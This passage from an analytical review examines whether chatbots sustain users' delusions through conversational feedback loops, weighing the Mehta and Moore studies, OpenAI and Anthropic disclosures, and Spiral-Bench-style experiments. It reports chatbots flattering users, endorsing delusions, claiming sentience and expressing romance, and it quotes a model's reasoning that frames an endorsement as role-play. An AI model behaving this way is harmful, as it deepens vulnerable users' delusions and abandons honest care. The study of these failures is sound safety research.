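The increase from 7% to 81% without any endorsement from the user makes the loop look stronger than it is. Even at 81%, the chatbot gives a sober reply about one time in five, and each sober reply weakens the store. The chance of an endorsement on the next turn is 62% after one sober reply, 45% after two in a row, and 18% after five.

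New endorsements partly refill the store, so the chance of another endorsement falls more slowly than it would if every reply were sober. With both effects included, it falls from 81% to roughly 50% after ten more replies and to between a quarter and a third after twenty. It eventually settles between 10% and 15%, slightly above the baseline, because an occasional endorsement still makes another more likely. For the average user in this model, the behaviour continues for perhaps a few dozen replies after its trigger and then mostly stops.

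The branching ratio, the number of further endorsements that one endorsement directly triggers, explains why the fade is so slow. Near the baseline, the ratio is only about 0.3. On the logarithmic scale, the same push raises the probability more in the middle of the range, so the ratio is very close to 1 when the chance of an endorsement is around 50%.

The average chatbot is thus close to the point where a run could sustain itself, but the coefficient for the chatbot's self-influence varies between users, with a standard deviation of 0.40. At one standard deviation above the mean (1.65 instead of 1.25), the calculated chance of an endorsement now tends to stay at one of two levels, about 14% or about 90%. A single sober reply lowers it from 90% to 75%, but the replies that follow tend to bring it back up. It takes about three sober replies in a row to push the conversation towards the lower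 level.

If the coefficients follow a bell curve, about one user in six, or roughly three of the 19, would be at least this far above the mean. For these users, the estimates do describe a self-sustaining loop, at least until a long enough series of sober replies occurs by chance. But this conclusion depends on how much users really differ, and 19 people are too few to measure that well. The interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.28 to 0.57.

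The average loop doesn't sustain itself, even when the model includes the average user's reactions. If the user and the chatbot both start by endorsing a delusion in every message and all four pathways operate at their mean strength, both rates of endorsement still gradually fall. In this model, a typical conversation needs something more to sustain the delusion, such as a new idea, a bad night or a user who returns to the subject.

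A user who endorses nothing may still be on the same subject. A request such as "write the next part of the prophecy" might not count as an endorsement, although it practically asks the chatbot for one. If the user sends twenty such requests, the statistical model will attribute the resulting endorsements to the chatbot's own earlier messages.

### What can pass for the chatbot's influence on itself

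The evidence for the chatbot's self-influence is the estimated coefficient, with a confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.44. The chi-square statistic of 2988 provides no support for self-influence, because both models in that comparison include it. The researchers also fitted the equations for the user and the chatbot separately, so removing the pathway from chatbot to user did not change the chatbot's equation.

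Comparing the full model with one that lacks self-influence would be easy, and the full model would almost certainly fit the data better. But that would show only that the chatbot's endorsements come in bunches. A changing background can also produce bunches, as the earlier discussion of Hawkes processes showed, so a fair comparison would need a model without self-influence whose background can change.

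The model's baseline varies between users but not between one user's conversations. If someone asks for help with a tax form in one conversation and discusses the chatbot's soul in another, the model uses the same baseline for both and has to count the difference as self-influence.

But an association that came only from such fixed differences would hardly fade. The estimated half-life is 2.52 replies (interval 2.43 to 2.62), so recent replies matter more than old ones.

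Changes of subject *within* a conversation are a more serious rival explanation. A hypothetical chat might alternate between the mission and everyday matters, with each stretch about the mission lasting ten replies on average. The chatbot in this example would endorse the delusion in 70% of its replies during those stretches and in 5% of the others, regardless of what it said before. If its overall rate were 28.6%, as in these logs, the chance that a reply endorses the delusion would be 57% after an endorsement and 17% after a reply without one. This difference would fade with a half-life of about four replies, not far from the paper's estimate, even though no reply influenced another.

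The annotator could also have made neighbouring labels correlate, because it labelled each message using the three before it as context. After a delusional reply, it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message, such as "Yes, exactly, and this is only the beginning", as delusional.

When messages alternate, the three messages before a chatbot's reply include only one of its earlier replies. Shared context could therefore exaggerate the influence of the immediately preceding reply, but it can't easily explain an association between replies ten turns apart. To measure the effect, researchers could relabel a sample of replies with the chatbot's previous message replaced by a neutral one, then check how many labels change.

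Mehta and colleagues found evidence of dependence over longer distances. Within each conversation, they correlated each pathway's accumulated influence at one message with its value several turns later. They used only conversations in which the user or the chatbot had endorsed a delusion at least three times. For the chatbot's self-influence, the correlation remained distinguishable from zero through a lag of 17 turns. In the first version, the correlation lasted through nine turns for the user's self-influence, eight for the chatbot's influence on the user and five for the user's influence on the chatbot.

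Some of this correlation is built into the calculation. The store is a running total, so neighbouring values share most of their content even if the endorsements occur at random. This overlap is greater for pathways with longer half-lives, which helps to explain why self-influence lasts longest in this analysis. At the estimated decay rate, the overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.26 between values five replies apart, 0.07 at ten and 0.01 at 17. A correlation of 0.01 is probably too small to detect in 19 users, so the endorsements themselves must have been clustered over distances of a dozen replies or more.

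This result is better evidence of clustering than the pairs of behaviours Moore and colleagues counted across all users, because fixed differences between users or conversations can't produce it, though a long stretch on one subject still can.

The model has no term for a message's position in the conversation either. If endorsements become more frequent as a chat grows longer, for whatever reason, the fitted model will attribute at least part of the rise to accumulated influence. The paper doesn't test length dependence separately, although its labels would allow it.

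The model also cannot show whether a delusional run continues after the chatbot challenges it. Sober replies all get the same label, whether they correct the delusion, refuse to continue or answer an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only endorsements and call for work on refusals and corrections. The half-life of 2.52 replies therefore describes how the influence fades over a mixture of all these replies. A firm correction might end the run at once, or it might have no more effect than an unrelated answer.

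The same researchers stress that their participants had relatively severe delusional episodes and chose to donate their logs, so the estimates may not apply to other users. They may not apply to other chatbots either, because the self-influence coefficient largely measures GPT-4o and could be different for later models.

Mehta and colleagues are more cautious in some places than in others. In the paper, they write that the better fit of the full model supports the hypothesis that chatbots influence humans, "thus instantiating feedback loops". On their project page, they describe the evidence as "consistent with feedback loops", which matches the analysis better. They also explain elsewhere in the paper that by "influence" they mean statistical dependence over time.

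The paper warns that training chatbots to be more consistent with themselves could prolong a delusional conversation once it has begun. If the pattern instead comes from a lasting subject or an insistent user, greater consistency would do little to prolong the conversation.

Other researchers should be able to narrow down the possibilities using only the labels, which Mehta and colleagues intend to publish with the analysis code but without the text of the messages. They could refit the model with a separate baseline for each conversation and a background that drifts over time, then see how much of the 1.25 remains. A coefficient close to zero would mean that changes of subject or mood had been mistaken for self-influence. If it stayed near 1.25, the case for a loop through the context would be considerably stronger, but something in the user's messages that the labels missed could still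 be driving the replies.

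## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported from their own systems

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have the conversations that the donated logs lack, including those in which the chatbot gave a sober answer and the user dropped the idea. They can also run their models on any conversation history. A company's figure is most useful for detecting a loop if it is a rate per message, compares early messages with late ones, and comes from a method that outsiders can check. None of the disclosures below meets all three conditions.

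### A fault present from the first message

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that, by the company's account, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea a user offered. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

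OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements for the separate changes.

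OpenAI's tests did not detect the fault, partly because one of them relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. This was an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Adler later complained that the company already had tools that could have caught such behaviour. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off.

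This episode fits independent failures better than a loop. Training had changed the model itself, so it could flatter users without having flattered them earlier in the conversation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote. The behaviour also appeared with one version of the model, and OpenAI described the earlier version it restored as more balanced.

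The feedback occurred in training, where users' ratings shaped the next version of the model. This can raise the failure rate in every conversation without making any reply depend on the one before it.

The episode doesn't rule out a loop within conversations, though. In a Hawkes process, doubling the background rate doubles the total number of failures, including those that earlier failures triggered. If GPT-4o was already prone to loops, the update would have started more of them.

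OpenAI has the data for a good test of whether a chat's history sustains sycophancy. Chats that began during those few days still contained the flattering replies after the rollback. If the restored model was more sycophantic in those chats than in the same users' other chats on similar subjects, something in the recent history was probably sustaining it. Neither post reports such a comparison. The closest is OpenAI's remark that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

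### "Less reliable in long interactions"

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the statement deserves some weight. But in that passage OpenAI gives no failure rates, doesn't define "long", and doesn't explain how it identified the problem.

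OpenAI's example is a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline at first but might, after many messages, give an answer that violates the safeguards. A model with a small, constant chance of failure in each reply would also do well at first and fail eventually. OpenAI is clearly claiming that the chance rises as a conversation gets longer, but the example doesn't demonstrate this.

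The same post has an example closer to delusion. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might fail to see the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. This could happen in the first reply, without a long chat.

### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs, had outside clinicians review the guides, and searched its traffic. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

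The 0.01% is the share of messages that show signs of illness, and it does not measure chatbot endorsements. If the affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. Because both published figures are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about one in fifteen to one in four, and it would be lower if these users write more than average. The signs are therefore concentrated in a small group of people, which we would expect with or without a loop.

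OpenAI mostly gave relative figures for the chatbot's own behaviour. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 on 3 October had cut undesired replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic, compared with the version of 15 August, but it did not publish the rate before or after. Clinicians who compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's found 39% fewer undesired ones. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time across the topics they rated.

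OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives absolute scores for a test that covers isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. An automated grader found that the August version of GPT-5 avoided disallowed content in 27.3% of cases and the October version in 92.6%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August score makes that version look much worse than it would in ordinary use. This selection also exaggerates the improvement, because a model with different weak spots would score higher even if it were no better overall. The addendum doesn't break the scores down by conversation length.

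OpenAI tested long conversations in October, but only on suicide and self-harm. It created a set of conversations, based on real-world scenarios, that were likely to make the model fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. According to the caption of a chart on requests for self-harm instructions, the October model "is safer and its safety holds up better over long conversations". This suggests that safety declined more steeply with conversation length in the previous model, which supports the August statement for this one topic.

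It isn't clear from the post whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. The difference is large because, if 5% of replies fail, few conversations with dozens of risky requests would have no failures.

### Too little influence from the history

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no results. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), a post mainly about violence, it wrote that ChatGPT had become better at recognising subtle warning signs across long conversations, but gave no figures.

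OpenAI published the figures in May, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

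In OpenAI's internal tests imitating high-risk situations, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, the default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI published no absolute rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

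These tests measure a different problem from a delusional loop. A user might mention despair early on and later ask a question that looks harmless by itself, and the model fails because it gives too little weight to the history. In a loop through the context, the model gives the history too much weight and continues the story in its earlier replies. Both faults would make safety decline in long chats, so OpenAI's August statement could describe either, and reducing one might not reduce the other.

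Safety summaries are still relevant to delusional spirals. Starting a new chat clears the chatbot's earlier endorsements from the context, but it also clears any warning signs, such as the user's remark that he hadn't slept for three days. A summary could keep the warning signs without the endorsements. However, OpenAI has limited this work to self-harm and harm to others, and it mentioned only biology and cyber safety as possible extensions.

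### Claude in conversations that had already drifted

After it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic published results from several kinds of test in a post on user well-being. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of simulated scenarios with several turns. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%.

This apparent length dependence could arise because longer conversations have more replies that can go wrong. If a single bad reply fails a scenario, a constant success rate of 98.6% per reply would give a score of 87% on ten-reply conversations, almost exactly Opus 4.5's actual score. The same calculation gives Opus 4.1 a score of 75%, well above its actual 56%. Opus 4.1 may have deteriorated during these conversations, or the multi-turn test may have been harder. That test used different scenarios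 and also checked other behavior, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions.

In the most relevant test, Anthropic had newer models take over partway through conversations that might already have gone wrong. Users had shared these real conversations through Anthropic's feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, but the newer model reads them as its own. Anthropic calls this "prefilling" and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving, because the model tries to stay consistent with the earlier dialogue.

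In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. On sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

These are the most direct results on persistence that either company has published. The test has a newer model continue a conversation that an older model began. If the older model's parameters had been the only thing sustaining the sycophancy, a much less sycophantic model should usually have recovered. Opus 4.5 did seem much less sycophantic in a separate test, where it scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In that test, one Claude model played a user for dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. But Opus 4.5 rarely corrected course when it continued an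 older model's conversation.

This result may not show a loop. Anthropic didn't select the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, so some of them may have contained little to correct. The user's messages also stayed in the history, and Anthropic reports no control in which the earlier replies were sober. The 10% could therefore reflect the influence of the earlier replies, the influence of the user's messages, or a model that rarely pushes back in any conversation.

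One of Anthropic's explanations involves a loop, but another does not require one. Anthropic says that a model given a prefilled conversation tends to stay consistent with its apparent past, which means that earlier replies shape later ones. But it attributes Opus 4.5's low score to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. That reduction would affect the model's replies with or without a bad history.

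For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic repeated the test with conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved in other kinds of advice. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented scenarios in which users push back, but couldn't say how much this training helped. The persistence of sycophancy seems to depend on training as well as on the conversation history, so developers can probably reduce it without shortening conversations.

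The same study measured sycophancy in about 38,000 real conversations where people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from the definition. The classifier checked whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that test if the user challenges it. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, and if they had twice as many replies, a constant failure rate per reply would raise 9% to 17%.

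### Escalation in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a much larger set, 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

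For beliefs, "severe" means that the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The figure includes fabricated information that has nothing to do with a delusion.

The 0.076% figure is also sensitive to rating errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that counts it as agreement when the model chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate". If the model wrongly rated only one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

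In the study, most of the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs belonged to groups in which the distortion escalated. Users typically sought validation, received it and built on it. For value judgements and actions, the pattern was usually stable. For example, a user might repeatedly ask whether her partner was in the wrong without the problem getting worse.

This is the best evidence from either company that delusional conversations get worse as they go on, but it comes from summaries of summaries. Opus 4.5 described each conversation, software grouped similar descriptions into 132 clusters, and a model summarized each cluster. Opus 4.5 then judged from each summary whether the conversations had escalated, and that judgment was applied to every conversation in the cluster, about 55 on average.

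Such summaries can exaggerate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that descriptions from the tool, then called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights, sometimes "assume the worst". But a general bias towards dramatic summaries should have affected all three kinds of distortion, and only distortions of belief mostly escalated, which makes it more likely that the difference is real.

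Even real escalation of this kind can happen without a rise in the failure rate. The researchers counted a conversation as escalating if, for example, the distortion spread to additional beliefs. Suppose a chatbot endorses one new false claim in every five replies throughout a conversation. After 50 replies the story contains ten false claims, perhaps involving the user's neighbours, his employer and the police, but the rate per message hasn't changed. Requests for a verdict on a partner don't accumulate the way a story does, which may be why only beliefs escalated.

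Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that users can give up their judgement "in ways that create a feedback loop with Claude". The pattern is consistent with a loop through the user, but the study didn't test whether Claude's validation changed what the user wrote next. A user who would have kept adding new persecutors regardless of Claude's replies would produce the same pattern.

The study also found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The rate was also higher when the user seemed more vulnerable. When a researcher pools conversations with such different rates, failures seem to cluster even if no failure causes another.

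Finally, the study supports OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 update. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Even people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them rated those conversations favourably, so training on such ratings could easily make a chatbot more validating. But a reward model doesn't have to reproduce this preference. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to choose among them. This barely changed the share of problematic replies.

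### What outsiders can check

| Disclosure | Rate per message | Comparison by length | Method open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI on long interactions, August 2025 | No | Claimed, without figures | No |
| OpenAI estimates, October 2025 | Only for signs of users' distress or emotional attachment, not for the chatbot's failures | Only for self-harm and suicide | No |
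| OpenAI on context, May 2026 | No | No; only relative gains within long chats | No |
| Claude in inherited conversations | Only for the reply after the handover | No | No; the conversations are private |
| Simulated users and Claude | No; one score per transcript | No | Partly; a version of the tool is public |
| Claude study of disempowerment | No; one rating per conversation | Only a summary of the trajectory | Partly; the prompts are public |

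Petri is a public tool that runs simulated conversations with a model and has another model grade them. In November 2025, Anthropic used it to compare its 4.5 models with competitors' models and reported that its own were the least sycophantic. An outside group can repeat that comparison. It could also have the grader score each reply instead of the whole transcript, to see whether sycophancy rises over dozens of exchanges.

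Outside researchers have also begun to get limited access to data from real conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford write questions that a language model then answered about Claude.ai conversations, roughly 250,000 per group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did the same for Anthropic's coding product. The researchers never saw the conversations, only tallies and summaries. Anthropic has publicly released all but a small share of those results. It could check the researchers' write-ups for accuracy and for privacy, safety and confidentiality problems, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

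The tool can count how often something happens in a conversation and record the number of user messages. A research group could therefore, in principle, compare the number of times a delusion was endorsed in the first and second halves of each conversation. This would test length dependence much better than anything in the table, provided that the model counts accurately over hundreds of messages.

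Researchers can't yet measure persistence from one chat to the next, because the tool doesn't support following users over time. A tally also can't show whether a sober reply at message 40 would have changed the reply at message 41. To test that, researchers need to change the conversation history themselves.

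## Experiments that control the conversation history

In a chat log, the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and the length of the conversation change together. Researchers who create or edit the conversation can hold some of these constant and vary the others.

Researchers can replace the person with a simulated user, either another language model or a fixed script. The chatbot then builds up its own history over many turns, and nobody is at risk. Researchers can also replay a recorded conversation to several models and compare their next replies. A replay stops any loop after one step, though, because the model's reply never becomes part of the conversation. A third method is to alter the history, for example by swapping only the chatbot's earlier replies, and see whether the next reply changes.

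### Simulated users who let the chatbot lead

Spiral-Bench, which Samuel Paech released in summer 2025, runs 20-turn conversations from 30 opening messages. The language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who talks about subjects such as conspiracies, mania or AI consciousness, and GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies. In the first results, GPT-5 scored highest with 87 points and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. Each score summarises whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot got worse as the conversations went on.

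In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 with 14 of these openings and the same simulated user. They ran each opening on each model twice, once through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand, and once through the API, the connection that software developers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants checked every reply for eight behaviours and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per reply for five of these behaviours.

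| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

One reply can contain several instances, so a score can exceed 3. ChatGPT-5's score of 0.78 could come from sycophancy on almost every turn, as Kirgis and colleagues describe it, or from strong sycophancy in about a quarter of its replies.

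The paper's turn-by-turn plots show that, on the website, the two models began with similar levels of delusion reinforcement and escalation but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations. ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's kept increasing until near the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help in the first five turns, but began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7.

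If each model had failed at a constant rate, independently of earlier turns, the gap between them would have been about the same from the first reply. A gap that opens during the conversation fits a loop better, because small differences in early replies can change what the user says next and grow over later turns.

The simulated user makes such a loop easy to produce, though, because it is instructed to trust the chatbot and to be "willingly led" into delusional thinking, but not to start it. The experiment therefore assumes that the chatbot can influence the user, which is half of any loop that runs through the user. But ChatGPT-5's replies became increasingly protective when the simulated user had the same instructions, so the instructions don't cause escalation by themselves.

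ChatGPT-4o's two versions followed the opposite pattern. The API version reinforced delusions and escalated more from the start, but the two were about level after turn 15. A loop that rises to a plateau could bring two different starting points to the same level. The scores would also converge if one reply could hold only so much delusional material.

Neither pattern shows whether a loop would run through the simulated user's messages or through ChatGPT-4o's own earlier replies. Both had changed by turn 15, and either could have been driving the next reply.

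Results also varied with the simulated user and the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench but did well with the personas in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), which concludes that Claude is susceptible to the type of user in Spiral-Bench. On the website, ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour outweighed its protective behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracies but in only two of the five about mania or psychosis.

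Such results can also go out of date within weeks. When Spiral-Bench tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same API endpoint in October, protective behaviour was more common.

### Scripts that escalate by themselves

With a fixed script, every model receives the same user messages whatever it replies, which rules out a loop through the simulated user's reactions. However, most scripts on this subject grow more delusional from message to message, so the results can depend on conversation length simply because later messages are more delusional.

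For example, a chatbot might endorse half of the delusional claims it receives, regardless of what came before. If a script makes such a claim in none of its first four messages, two of the next four, and all of the last four, the share of the chatbot's replies that endorse one will rise from 0% to 25% to 50% entirely because of the script. Researchers could check for this by also sending each message in a new chat.

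*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. It concludes that all the models tended to perpetuate delusions, enable harm and intervene too little. It also argues that longer conversations are probably more harmful, since 12 turns were enough to produce this behaviour. That may be true, but the study didn't test longer conversations.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) used a longer script, with one message a day for 30 days. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. On day 1 he asks whether companies might be tracking his data, and by day 10 he asks whether someone is targeting people like him to alter their thoughts. The researchers sent the script to 15 models. Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable clinical framing, in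 which the model consistently treats the messages as signs of a mental health problem.

The same 30 messages led to very different conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first used a clinical framing on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so by day 6. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. These four models gave more emotional support as the user got worse, but kept treating his suspicions as ordinary questions.

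Six other models from three companies all switched to a clinical framing between day 21 and day 26. Their replies had differed for three weeks, so the similar timing most likely came from the script of user messages they shared. Either the messages from those days were alarming enough on their own to cause the switch, or the user's messages had together given enough evidence of a problem by then.

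The results also suggest that safe responses can persist. Nine models reached a stable clinical framing, and the published day counts imply that each kept it on every remaining day. A model's own sober replies might help keep its later replies sober, just as earlier endorsements might lead to more. But the user was also getting worse, which gave the models more reason each day to keep treating him as ill.

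The experiment included only one conversation per model, so some of the differences in timing may be due to chance. The scale also doesn't measure endorsement. A model can recognise that a user is unwell and still respond badly, as GPT-5.1 may have done when it adopted a clinical framing but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

### Replaying real logs

For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues gave 16 models 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the chatbot logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. Each model first received only the user's opening message and wrote a reply. It then received that message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and replied again. Moore and colleagues repeated this to the end of the stretch without ever adding the model's own replies to the history.

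Each stretch showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. GPT-5.1 judged whether each new reply showed that behaviour. The table gives results for three behaviours and some of the models.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% |
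| **Models from 2024 and 2025** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% |
| **Models from 2026** | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% |

Given the same conversation histories, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about 1 in 80 replies and Grok 4.20 in more than 3 in 5. So a history full of endorsements doesn't force a model to add another. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since Grok 4.20 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

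GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in only 36.7% of its replies, although it had also written 85.4% of the original replies. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected harmful stretches. Selection can produce a large drop even without a loop. Suppose GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 37% of its replies throughout the logs, independently each time. About 1 in 140 runs of ten replies would then contain at least eight endorsements by chance. The logs contain about 175,000 chatbot replies, so there would be more than 100 such runs, and the researchers needed only 50 stretches for this behaviour. When the model answered the same messages again, the rate would fall back to 37%.

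The replay also used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, without ChatGPT's standing instructions or saved memories. If those instructions or memories contributed to the original endorsements, the replay underestimates how often users received endorsements.

One model's written reasoning hints at how earlier conversation can shape a reply. In one log, a user wanted to travel the world and encourage people to honour their AI's autonomy. Before replying, Qwen3.5-397B described the exchange as creative role-play that was already "ongoing and established". It reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. Its reply called the plan "the mission I was born for." This is consistent with the account in which a model takes on a character from the conversation, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always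 reveal what determined its answer.

Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 showed 2.6 percentage points less delusional behaviour at its high reasoning setting, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 0.4 points more. But in the earlier experiments on long tasks, models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their own past mistakes. This might be because a model can recheck a calculation and find the wrong answer, but has no such error to find when it is playing a role in a love story.

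### The same message after a longer history

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a 116-turn conversation to test whether a chatbot's reply depends on earlier history as well as the user's latest message. One of the researchers had created the conversation with GPT-5 by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

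The researchers sent the same set of test messages to five models with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. The latest message was the same each time, so differences between the conditions must come from the history.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk replies, which tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave low-risk replies and intervened more strongly when the history was longer. These safer models often took responsibility for the earlier replies, although GPT-5 had written them, and used the established relationship to redirect Lee.

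A general decline over long inputs can't explain why some models improved. The models must have used the history differently, either as a story to continue or as evidence that Lee was ill. Endorsements would lead to more endorsements only in the first case.

Lee's messages are probably a large part of that evidence. Asking whether to stop seeing friends sounds harmless at the start of a chat but alarming from someone who thinks his friends are simulated. A safe model could therefore improve because it has more information about the user, whatever the earlier replies contained. The longer histories were also more delusional, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

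Opus 4.5 did much worse in Anthropic's own continuation test, where it rarely corrected course in conversations that might have been sycophantic. It may recognise blatant delusions more easily than ordinary flattery.

Moore and colleagues also added real history in smaller steps, but only for GPT-5.4. They placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. For every 100 messages added, they estimated that delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6, while discouragement of harm fell by about 4. Sycophancy showed no clear change. If the effect stayed constant, 400 extra messages would roughly double GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour, which was 15.6% without them.

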